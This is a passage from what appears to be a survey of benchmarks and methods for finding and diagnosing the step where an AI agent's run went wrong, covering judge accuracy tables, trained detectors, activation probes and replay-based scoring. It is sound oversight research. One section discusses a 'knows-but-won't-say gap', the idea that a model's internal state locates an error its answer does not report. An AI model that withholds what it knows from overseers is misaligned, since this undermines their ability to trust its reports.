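|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 37.7% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 21.9% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 54.2% |
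| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 11.8% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 31.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 33.7% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 41.5% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 23.8% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 35.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 19.1% | 23.4% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 29.2% | 39.9% |

The best scores for finding the exact step were 26.8% for software and 32.3% for terminal work. Judges often chose a step near the mistake, and GPT-5.5's software score more than doubled when answers within three steps counted. But that allowance is generous, because it accepts up to seven steps, about a quarter of an average software run with a mistake.

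These scores combine localisation with detection, because a judge that answers "no mistake" cannot name the right step. Claude Opus 4.6 reported a mistake in only 31.7% of the software runs that had one. When it did report one, it named the right step about 23% of the time, not far behind GPT-5.5's 27%, so most of the gap between their scores comes from detection. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best by this measure too, at 38%.

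All six judges did better on bioinformatics, with exact scores of 37% to 63%. Those runs are much shorter, and half of the first mistakes come within the first few steps. The annotators of these runs also saw suggestions written by models. They were told to check every step independently, but the suggestions may still have made some labels closer to the answers a model would give.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a mistake is easier than locating it. They base this on detection F1, which reached 69.9 out of 100 for software and 88.2 for terminal work, but a judge that flagged every run would score almost as well. The table below adds the share of clean runs that each judge flagged, calculated from the published figures.

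| Judge | Software: mistakes detected | Clean runs flagged | F1 | Terminal: mistakes detected | Clean runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 65.1 | 97% | 70% | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 34% | 63.7 | 93% | 58% | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 42.8 | 92% | 51% | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 69.9 | 98% | 79% | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 39% | 64.9 | 92% | 72% | 85.2 |
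| Qwen 3.5 397B | 74% | 54% | 65.0 | 84% | 62% | 82.4 |
| Flagging every run | 100% | 100% | 67.5 | 100% | 100% | 85.7 |

On the software runs, only GPT-5.5 scored higher than a rule that flags every run, by 2.4 points. Scores on the terminal runs are higher mainly because three quarters of those runs contain a mistake. Every judge flagged at least half of the clean terminal runs, although some of these may be failures that the annotators could not attribute to a single step.

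GPT-5.5 flagged too much in both settings, while Claude Opus 4.6's bias changed with the task. Rahman and colleagues present Claude Opus 4.6 as a cautious judge that misses real failures. That fits the software runs, but in terminal work it caught 92% of the mistakes and flagged 51% of the clean runs. An operator therefore could not correct for its bias with one fixed adjustment.

### Scout, a small model trained to find mistakes

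Rahman and colleagues also used their labels to train Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters. They first showed Gemini 3 Flash the human labels and had it explain every step in a run, then kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched those labels. Scout learned to write such explanations without seeing the labels. In a second stage, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and training reinforced the ones that scored best against the labels.

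The scoring rule was difficult to design because most steps are correct. If Scout earned a reward only for labelling every step correctly, it would almost never earn one on a long run. An average of two recall rates, the share of correct steps that it leaves alone and the share of wrong steps that it catches, has the opposite problem. Suppose that a run has 30 steps, of which three are wrong:

| Scout's analysis | Correct steps left alone | Wrong steps caught | Average | Product |
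|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every step correct | 27 of 27 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Calls every step wrong | 0 of 27 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Catches two errors, with three false alarms | 24 of 27 | 2 of 3 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the average, Scout could get half the reward without finding anything. Multiplying the two rates gives zero if Scout ignores either kind of step. But the product is also zero if Scout suspects a mistake and picks the wrong step, so early in training all four analyses might score zero and Scout would have nothing to learn from. The final reward is therefore 70% the product and 30% whether Scout was right that the run contained a mistake. The last analysis in the table would earn 0.7 × 0.59 + 0.3, or 0.71. On a clean run, Scout earns the 70% only if it labels every step as correct.

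Scout reportedly located first mistakes more accurately than the large judges on 258 runs kept out of training, and also on runs from bioinformatics, a field absent from its training. Rahman and colleagues do not tabulate these scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. Some of it may come from Scout having learned the annotators' conventions, since the large judges had only a short definition in the prompt.

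The gains in choosing among finished runs are better documented. Given about five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, Scout picked the one it considered most likely to be correct. This raised the success rate from 81.8%, for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Choosing with Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 84.3%, and choosing with Gemini 3 Flash gave 80.9%, slightly worse than a single attempt. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, compared with 76.8% for the best single agent. These gains show that training on step labels produced a useful detector, but they don't measure how well it finds the step where a run went wrong, because Scout only had to rank whole runs.

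### Long runs and inherited errors

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The judge has to name the root cause, defined as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. The median number of steps after the root cause is 48, and 28.4% of the runs have more than 100.

In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly room prices as if they covered a two-night stay. Other agents then built the itinerary on those totals. A later check corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget but not the lodging total. A judge could easily blame the failure on the budget mistake, which is discussed openly in the record, even though it was corrected.

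All the methods in the table below used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | How it searches | Exact step | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole record in one prompt | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step-by-step | Reads forward, one step at a time | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Binary search | Repeatedly picks the half with the error | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| FALAT | Traces which decisions depend on which | 2.8% | 12.5% |
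| ECHO | Combines several levels of context and takes a vote | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| RCTA | Collects suspect steps, then checks earlier instructions | 24.1% | 37.4% |

RCTA is Zhang, Feng and colleagues' own method. It divides the record into segments and has the model summarise each one and list suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of those steps, along with earlier messages in which one agent instructed another. Finally, the model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or arose when an agent carried it out. If a planner gives a wrong instruction and a worker follows it, the planner's message is the root cause.

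A stronger model helped the simple all-at-once method more than it helped RCTA. On a sample of 200 runs, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol raised all-at-once's score from 7.5% to 17.0% and RCTA's from 27.0% to 30.0%. RCTA's best score with any model was 31.5%, with Kimi K3. RCTA was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran it three times on the same 30 runs, any two attempts gave the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

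People also found the task hard. Twenty-two computer science students labelled the runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements and discarded 60 runs that remained ambiguous or poorly supported, so the final labels should be more reliable than one student's answer. Still, RCTA's 24.1% looks less poor when compared with the students' 40.3% agreement rate.

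The cause of a failure should be harder to find when a run continues long after it, because one error tends to produce others. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The longer a run continues after its first mistake, the more wrong steps a judge has to rule out as the cause, and it must also check every later step in case one repaired the error.

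The later errors can also be easier to notice than the original one, a problem that *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls "downstream contamination". In its example from Who&When, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends later steps on failed attempts to recover.

The evidence for an effect of distance is mixed. With the same model, RCTA found the right step in 41.8% of Who&When runs, which have a median length of ten steps, but those runs also involve different tasks. Within LongRCA Bench, its accuracy was 34.8% on runs of up to 63 steps and 19% to 24% on longer ones. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues grouped runs by the distance from the root cause to the end, RCTA's accuracy on software tasks fell from 53.5% in the nearest third to 30.2% in the farthest, but on travel planning it rose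 from 16.3% to 21.4%. The amount of text had a more consistent effect. On travel planning and service tasks, all six methods did worse on the third of runs with the most text than on the third with the least. Reading a large amount of text may therefore be as hard as tracing a long chain of consequences.

### Signals inside the judge

SOAP, a method from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, is meant to trace inherited errors to their source. It feeds a run to an open-weight model and gives each step a suspicion score based on how the model's internal representation of that step compares with patterns from other failed runs. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier passage, to pass suspicion from later steps back to the steps they depend on.

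With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP identified the right step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best prompting method with the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP does not train on labelled steps, but it uses labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings. On one set of web and file tasks, SOAP scored 23.2%, lower than the 28.3% scored by a prompting method that used GPT-4o.

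Zheng and colleagues tested whether small models' internal activations contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations at the end of each step and estimates whether that step is the mistake. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the right step in 14.3% of the short runs with the best of three prompts, while the probe identified it in 47.6%. On the long runs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%.

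Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled Who&When runs, while the prompted model was given no labelled examples. The probe could have learned the annotators' habits, or the positions where mistakes usually occur, as well as any information about the error in the model's internal state.

The researchers then tried to make the model use this information. Some of its attention heads, the components that select which earlier text to draw on, tend to focus on the faulty step. The researchers used labelled runs to identify these heads, combined their outputs to pick a step, and fed the result into the heads that shape the answer. This raised the Qwen model's score on the short runs to 30.2%, which confirms that some attention heads carry useful information about the mistake. The result is weaker evidence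 that the model had already identified the faulty step, because the intervention pushes it to output the step picked by heads that were chosen for being right on labelled runs.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

It would be a mistake to conclude from these scores that Traverse is easier than LongRCA Bench or harder than Who&When. The benchmarks ask for different things:

| Benchmark | What the judge must name | Runs with a mistake | Can it answer "no mistake"? | How near misses count |
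|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest step whose correction would make the run succeed | All | Not when it reads the whole record | Separate scores within 1 to 5 steps, long runs only |
| TRAIL | Every error, with place and type | 144 of 148 | It lists as many errors as it finds | The joint score needs the right place and type |
| Traverse | First mistake, even if the agent recovered | 885 of 1,423 | Yes | Separate scores within 1 and 3 steps |
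| LongRCA Bench | Earliest decisive error left unrepaired | All | No | Separate score within 5 steps |
| BenchTrace | Up to three ranges that most need improvement | All | Yes, in a separate question | An overlap of 0.6 passes |

In the refund run, the correct answer under the rules of Who&When, Traverse and LongRCA Bench is step 3, where the agent chose the outdated policy. If the agent had noticed the word "superseded" at step 5 and switched to the 2026 file, but then mistyped the refund at step 6, the answer under Traverse would still be step 3, because that was the first mistake. Under Who&When and LongRCA Bench, it would be step 6, because the agent had already repaired the earlier error.

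The benchmarks count steps differently. In the trip-planning run, the agent recorded five room prices in a single output, which the log splits into steps 73 to 77, and the error is labeled at step 73. A judge that named step 74, which holds the room the agents chose, would have found the right output and error but missed the labeled step.

Knowing that a run contains a mistake also changes the task. On Who&When, a judge reading the whole record is told to choose an agent even if none made an obvious mistake, so it can still guess correctly when unsure. On Traverse, an unsure judge might answer "no mistake" and miss the step, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on most of the software runs with mistakes.

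Scores that allow for near misses still can't be compared directly, because the same allowance covers a larger share of a short run than of a long one. Five steps either way can cover all of a ten-step Who&When run but only about 8% of a typical LongRCA Bench run. RCTA's 37.4% within five steps on LongRCA Bench is further above chance than GPT-5.5's 48.7% within three steps on Traverse's software runs, because a random guess would succeed about 8% of the time in a typical LongRCA Bench run and up to about 25% of the time in an average Traverse software run.

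## Naming the cause of a failure

A model can name the cause of a failure by choosing a category from a list, by explaining the fault in words, or by proposing a repair. In the refund run, the category might be "ignored a warning", the explanation might be that the agent applied the 2024 policy although the folder marked it as superseded, and the repair might be to open the 2026 file before working out the refund. A category is the easiest to score, but a judge can pick the right one by luck, and it gives little guidance on what to change. A repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. The instruction "use the newest policy file" would have corrected the refund even if the judge had wrongly diagnosed an arithmetic error.

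Scores also depend on whether the judge has to find the faulty step itself. BenchTrace gives the judge the true range of steps, but most other tests of diagnosis don't, so a judge may name the wrong cause because it picked the wrong step.

### Checking a run against rules

AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built at Microsoft, has to find the step and the category together. Their collection has 170 failed runs (an earlier version had 115) and nine categories, such as a malformed tool call, a misread result or a request that lacks necessary information. AgentRx does not show the whole problem to a judge at once. It first looks for broken rules:

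1. It writes rules for the whole run, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools and on the company's policy, if there is one.
2. At each step, it adds rules based on the task and on what has happened so far.
3. It checks every rule that applies to the step. Code handles simple matters such as a missing field, and a language model handles rules that need interpretation.
4. It records each violation in a log, with the evidence.
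5. A judge reads the run, the log and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each category. It then names the first step that explains the failure and gives the category. It may overrule the log.

In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a rule that this number must match the tool's response, counted the options in the response, and logged a violation.

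The table shows how often GPT-5 named the right category. The second column gives the score for always choosing the most common category in that set.

| Runs | Most common category | Judge alone | Judge with log and checklist | Best version of AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (39) | 33.3% | 30.8% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Cloud incidents (42) | 33.3% | 58.7% | 59.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks (44) | 34.1% | 35.6% | 42.4% | 46.2% |
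| Mixed, from earlier collections (45) | 33.3% | 46.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On two of the four sets, the judge alone did about as well as always giving the same answer. AgentRx did better than the judge alone on all four, but the last column reports the best of several versions for each set, and no single version produced all four figures. The benefit also depends on the judge. With o3 in place of GPT-5, the log and checklist together helped on customer service and cloud incidents but not on the other two sets.

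None of these judges received the true step, but Barke and colleagues tried making the judge choose a step before choosing a category. When the judge had no log, this raised its category accuracy by at most three points.

On the customer-service runs, AgentRx with the log and checklist never recognised an under-specified request, although the annotators gave that as the cause of a third of the failures. This category includes cases where the agent goes ahead without asking the customer for a missing detail, which a judge could easily classify as a failure to follow instructions. The log can also point the judge towards the wrong category. One cloud run failed because the agent's query could not reach its endpoint, which is a system failure, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had called the tool.

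Barke and colleagues check a predicted category against four targets: the critical failure (the one from which the agent never recovered), any failure in the run, the earliest failure and the last. Suppose an agent sends a malformed call and corrects it, then misreads a result and never recovers, and finally runs into a login page. "Misread result" matches the critical failure, while "blocked access" is wrong about the cause but still counts as right under the "last" and "any" standards. The "any" standard is very lenient for the web and file tasks, where 44 runs contain 295 labelled failures. On those runs, the best version of AgentRx matched the critical failure in 46.2% of cases and the last failure in 39.4%, so it was doing more than naming the most recent failure.

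### Narrow questions about a graph

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. Its system, AgentScope, turns the run into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links show which steps depend on which. Each node has separate fields for the step's purpose, its reasoning and action, and signals such as a claim that information is missing. AgentScope then runs a separate check for each of ten failure modes, showing a language model only the relevant part of the graph. For example, the check for a mismatched action tests whether a tool call fits the purpose stated in the step before. A last stage picks the failure that best explains the outcome.

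Bi and colleagues built the 303-run test set, AgentErrata, by planting faults in successful runs and checking the results by hand, so they knew the cause of each failure. Without access to the task's solution, GPT-4o named the right failure mode in 20.6% of runs on its own and 43.6% as part of AgentScope. GPT-5.1 did so in 18.2% of runs on its own and 45.9% in AgentScope. Access to the solution did not help AgentScope, which then scored 41.6% with GPT-4o and 44.9% with GPT-5.1.

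Guessing among ten modes would score about 10%, so even the plain judge did better than chance. The size of AgentScope's lead is less certain. Its ten checks correspond exactly to the ten kinds of fault that the researchers planted, and natural failures may fit them less well. The scoring also accepts an answer if any of the predicted modes is right, so a method that guessed three different modes would be right 30% of the time.

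Here too the judge had to find the faulty step, and it often named the right failure mode without finding that step. GPT-4o located only 2.8% of the faults on its own. With AgentScope it located 30.0%, which means it named the right mode but blamed the wrong step in at least 13.5% of runs. Bi and colleagues suggest that once AgentScope has detected a failure, it can also recover the cause reliably. Establishing that would require a joint score for each run rather than two separate averages.

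### When the step and the cause must both be right

That joint score is available for agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SearchAuditBench, a collection of 1,243 failed runs by eight such agents. The judge gets the question, the wrong answer and the whole run. It is told that the answer is wrong, but it isn't shown the right one and cannot search. It must name the critical step, choose one of six root causes and propose a repair.

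| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated possible answers badly | 27.2% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for the decisive evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer that breaks a condition in the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified source reliance | Relied on a source without checking it | 16.5% |
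| Entity–relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or other target | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | Answered without evidence, where no other cause fits | 3.0% |

One task was to find the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two ways. No such cube exists, by Fermat's Last Theorem. The agent noticed at the start that 1729 is not a cube, since 12³ is 1728, but later gave it as the answer. The annotator labelled this failure "constraint neglect".

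Getting the category right matters because different causes need different repairs. Searching too little was the main fault in fewer than a quarter of these runs, although a developer might assume that this is why a search agent fails. In 25.0% of all the failures, the agent had already retrieved material that contained the correct answer word for word.

The table compares a single prompt with SearchAuditor, Liang and colleagues' own method. SearchAuditor has the same model read the run three times with different instructions: freely, working back from conditions in the question that the evidence does not support, and working forward from a plan. A further call settles disagreements by looking at the disputed steps. A step counts as right if it falls within a short range the annotator considered acceptable.

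| Judge | Method | Step | Cause | Step and cause | Repair, where both are right | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Single prompt | 51.9% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 80.7% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | SearchAuditor | 58.7% | 54.8% | 38.1% | 84.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Single prompt | 47.1% | 47.6% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SearchAuditor | 54.8% | 50.7% | 33.7% | 73.0% | 24.6% |
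| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single prompt | 43.8% | 41.6% | 25.3% | 53.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SearchAuditor | 48.4% | 44.2% | 30.6% | 61.8% | 18.9% |

Unlike AgentErrata's figures, these can be used to compare how often the judge named the right cause when it found the step and when it missed it. GPT-5.5 with SearchAuditor named the right cause in 65% of cases when it found the step (38.05 divided by 58.73) and 41% when it missed it. Always answering "candidate mismanagement" would score 27%. The judge's diagnoses were more accurate when it found the step, perhaps partly because some runs are easier in both respects, but about a third of those diagnoses were still wrong.

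AgentRx, adapted to search agents and run on GPT-5.5, named the cause in 50.9% of cases, no better than the single prompt. Its rules may help less on the open web, where no company policy or database format determines which steps are correct.

The collection leaves out the most ambiguous failures. Liang and colleagues began with 1,674 runs that an automatic evaluator had marked wrong. They dropped runs where the evaluator or the question was at fault, where several errors were equally serious, or where the cause could not be determined from the record. A judge reviewing an unfiltered set would see many more cases without a clear answer.

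### Explaining a fault

A failure category leaves out most of what a developer wants to know, so some evaluations ask people to assess the judge's written reasons. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models review 225 runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. The models assessed each step separately, with access only to the run up to that point, and wrote whether the step was wrong and why. The task did not require them to pick one faulty step from the whole run.

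Three professional data scientists then reviewed the flagged steps alongside the full run. They marked each flag as "spot on", the right location with poor reasoning, or a step the judge should not have flagged. They agreed with the strongest judge on location for about 88% of its flags and on reasoning for about 65%. If both figures are shares of all its flags, the judge gave a wrong or inadequate explanation for roughly a quarter of the errors it correctly flagged.

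The annotators looked only at steps that a judge had flagged, so the 88% is not a localisation score like those for Traverse or LongRCA Bench. Errors that every judge overlooked did not lower the figure, and a judge that flagged one blatant mistake per run and missed all the others could score 100%. The annotators also read the judge's explanation before giving their own view, which may have inclined them to accept it. They agreed well with one another, at 0.78 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa, though only 15 runs went to all three.

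The gap between flagging and explaining is easier to trust than either figure, because the same annotators looked at the same flags for both. The gap also fits the results on search agents, where judges that had found the right step often gave the wrong cause.

### Proposing a repair

In SearchAuditBench, GPT-5.5 with SearchAuditor identified both the step and the cause correctly on 38.1% of runs, and its repairs succeeded on 84.8% of those. The benchmark did not grade its repairs on the other runs. This rule avoids rewarding lucky advice, but it also excludes advice that would have worked despite a mistaken diagnosis, such as the instruction to use the newest policy file.

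The annotators wrote three to five requirements for each repair. The requirements describe how the agent should proceed from the critical step, such as which source to open or which condition to recheck, without revealing the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the repairs, and a repair had to meet every requirement to pass. An independent annotator checked 200 of these verdicts and agreed with 82.5% of them (kappa 0.65). The annotator rejected 14 of the 100 repairs in that sample that the grader had passed. Only a replay can show whether a repair that meets the requirements would rescue the run.

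*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematical solutions to test detection, localisation with diagnosis, and repair as separate tasks. The tasks draw on one collection of solutions, but each has its own items. In the first, the model judges whether a solution is correct. In the second, it identifies the first wrong step and the type of error. In the third, it is given a solution that stops just before the faulty step, so it doesn't have to locate the error. It must explain what should change and propose the next step.

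| Model | Correct or not | First wrong step | Type of error | Explanation of the repair | Repair overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 50.9% | 43.4% | 77.2% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 49.7% | 42.8% | 72.9% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.8% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 63.5% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 70.1% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.1% | 44.6% | 58.1% | 54.9% | 24.7% |

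Scores did not fall steadily from detection to repair. Some of the weakest results were on the yes-or-no question, where all eleven models scored between 44% and 57%, about what random guessing would score if half of the solutions were correct. Poor mathematical ability is probably not the reason, since GPT-5.2 scored 99.0% on the AIME 2025 competition problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro identified the type of error more often than its location. But a yes-or-no answer, a step number and a graded explanation have different chances of being right by luck, so a higher score on one task does not mean that task is easier.

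Kuang and colleagues conclude that models can explain why a change is necessary but cannot turn the explanation into a usable next step. Their figures cast doubt on this. For nine of the eleven models, the overall repair score is 45% of the explanation score, to within rounding. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 77.2 for explanation and 34.7 for repair overall. This would happen if the explanation carried 45% of the marks and the proposed next step earned nothing. A fault in how the benchmark scored those steps seems more likely than nine models, including GPT-5.2, never proposing an acceptable one.

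One of their examples shows how a misplaced diagnosis leads to a useless repair. The task was to find the limit of (eˣ − 1 − x)/x² as x approaches 0, which is 1/2. Step 4 of the solution wrongly gave the derivative of 2x as 1, and step 5 substituted x = 0 and got 1. A model blamed step 5 and advised recomputing the final limit. Following that advice would keep the faulty derivative and give 1 again.

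### How far the cause depends on the labels

Every score for categories assumes that a failure has one correct label. Step 3 of the refund run, where the agent chose the outdated policy, shows how loose that assumption can be:

| List of causes | Categories | Labels that would fit step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentRx | 9 | Misinterpretation of tool output, because the agent took in only part of the file list; or failure to follow instructions, because it did not apply the shop's current policy |
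| AgentScope | 10 | Wrong context, because it used invalid information; or context miss, because it overlooked the word "superseded" |
| SearchAuditBench | 6 | Unverified source reliance |

A judge could identify the mistake correctly and still be marked wrong for choosing another reasonable label. Bi and colleagues planted the faults, which determines the official label, but a second label could still fit just as well.

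Liang and colleagues began with a longer list of causes, but the labels overlapped. An agent that settled on a wrong answer might have committed too early, accepted an unmet condition or explained away contrary evidence. They merged several labels, reviewed the runs again and wrote rules for choosing between similar causes. But only one person labelled each run in the final collection, so we don't know how often a second expert would have chosen a different cause. GPT-5.5 with SearchAuditor got 45% of the causes wrong, though some of those errors may be debatable.

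Agreement between annotators varies widely in the studies that measured it. Barke and colleagues reported a high kappa (0.89), but their annotators shared a checklist for doubtful cases and labelled runs from the same three settings that had shaped the categories. Agreement between BenchTrace's two annotating models was far lower. For Traverse, agreement between two AI labellers was reportedly 0.66 on broad families of failure but 0.30 on the finer categories.

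Models probably disagree about the cause of some failures because they disagree about where the failure occurred. *ReCast* (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs, and all three chose the same step in 766 of them (51%). When models choose different steps, they are describing different mistakes, so there is no reason to expect their categories to match.

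Broader categories would make the labels more consistent but less useful. Two reviewers of the refund run would readily agree on "reasoning failure", but a developer could not tell from that label whether to change the agent's instructions, add a check on policy dates or delete the old file.

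## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A label records where an annotator believes a run went wrong. Researchers can test it by changing that step and letting the agent continue, to see whether the run then succeeds. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed customer-service runs in a similar way, and their results cast doubt on many of the labels used to score judges.

### When the last step is usually the answer

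Most of the failures studied are omissions, in which the agent stops early, often by handing the customer to a person, without having done any lasting damage. The correct actions would still have worked at the end of such a run, so no step made the failure unavoidable. The labelling rule still has to name a step, so it names the one where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Always naming the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of five sets of runs.

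| Agent and setting | Failed runs | Last-step rule | Best method in the main comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% | −85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% | −35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% | −36 |
| Gemma 2 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 44% | +4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 32% | +17 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. The rule fails on the Qwen runs because that agent more often did something harmful in the middle of a run.

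Naagarajan and Streif tested which failures had a decisive step by cutting each run after every step, applying the correct actions from there, and checking whether the database could still reach the right final state. Only 66 of the 596 failures in their larger collection had a point after which it could not. These made up 36% of the airline failures and 2% of the shop failures. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule using only a step's position scored 44%, about the same as random guessing, which scored 43% because these runs are very short.

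Their correction is to subtract what position alone can achieve:

positional lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule

Each candidate rule names the same position in every run, either the first, the middle or the last step. The researchers choose the best rule on half of the runs and test it on the other half, so that the selection does not inflate its score. A positive lift means that a method did better than these rules, but a method with a negative lift may still have used the content of the runs. A Mistral judge scored 41% on the Llama 8B airline runs, but 85% once its prompt explained that the label for an omission is the point where the agent gives up. Most of its errors had come from applying a different definition of "decisive".

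Several published methods do better on Who&When than simple rules that always name the step in a given position. On the short runs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, while RAFFLES reaches 51.6%, CORRECT 38.1%, and AgenTracer 37.3% or 42.9%, depending on whether it sees the correct answer. On the long runs, always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time, while CHIEF reaches 29.3% and RAFFLES 27.6%. The best scores from the original Who&When study, 25.4% on the short runs and 8.6% on the long ones, do not clearly beat these rules. Always naming the second step is a stronger rule on the short runs, where it is right 26.0% of the time. The four newer methods still beat it wherever they clearly beat the first-step rule on those runs.

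### Run length as a baseline for detection

Detection scores need a similar check, because failed runs often differ from successful ones in length. On the 660 runs of the main test, transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.640 and the number of steps gave 0.716. Both scored higher than the Mistral judge, which did no better than guessing.

The activation-based detector did better still, scoring 0.787. It averages the activations over the steps of successful runs, measures how far each step of a new run lies from that average, and scores the run by its most unusual step. It needs no examples of failure. It was far better than counting steps on the shop runs (0.794 against 0.585), but barely better on the airline runs (0.783 against 0.769). The planned significance tests compared it with transcript length and a text-based detector, but not with step count, which was the stronger baseline.

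Part of the detector's score reflects transcript length. Its AUROC fell to 0.679 after the researchers removed what length could predict. It fell to 0.624 on a set of failures in which no tool had returned an error, which ordinary software alarms miss. The text-based detector was less stable, scoring 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. The agent's settings were the same in both cases, so the detector was partly measuring how the simulated customer wrote.

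### Scoring a correction by what the agent does next

Naagarajan and Streif use replay to check labels. Replay can also replace labels, if a diagnosis counts as right when acting on it makes the agent succeed. But an agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs by teams of agents without changing anything. Only 68% of the reruns reproduced the original failure, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Most of the others failed in a different way, but some succeeded, so crediting a method with every changed outcome would credit it with some successes it did not cause.

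Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build a benchmark that subtracts this luck. Its agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online shop with refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. The tasks contain traps much like the one in the refund run, including outdated policies and memos that the agent has to find. The main test works as follows:

1. A model reads the full record of a failed run and learns that the run failed, but not why.
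2. It names one step and one action to replace the agent's action there.
3. The program restores the state before that step by repeating every earlier action, and checks that each result matches the record exactly.
4. It carries out the replacement, shows the agent the result, and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times.
5. It repeats the procedure with the agent's original action at the same step. This is the placebo.

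The score, called causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

ρ(t, a′) = (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

Here *t* is the chosen step, *a′* is the replacement and *aₜ* is the original action. *Y* is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers five continuations. A program checks success to the cent. The model cannot pass the agent a message, because the program deletes free-text reasons and shortens other text. This test is stricter than the one on search agents, where a grader compared proposed repairs with written requirements and nobody ran the repairs.

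The subtraction is fair only if the program restores the state correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of an environment in which tools fail at random. The restored copies agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files lacked the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

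*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports similar trouble with 71 failed runs from AppWorld. Only 42 replayed faithfully under the original settings, but 68 did when the researchers reset the random-number generator before every interaction. Most mismatches were trivial, such as a different login expiry time. When the printed text did not have to match, the gap between the two setups shrank from 26 runs to four. OpsWorld avoids the problem because the agent is its only source of randomness.

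### Thirteen corrections of one run

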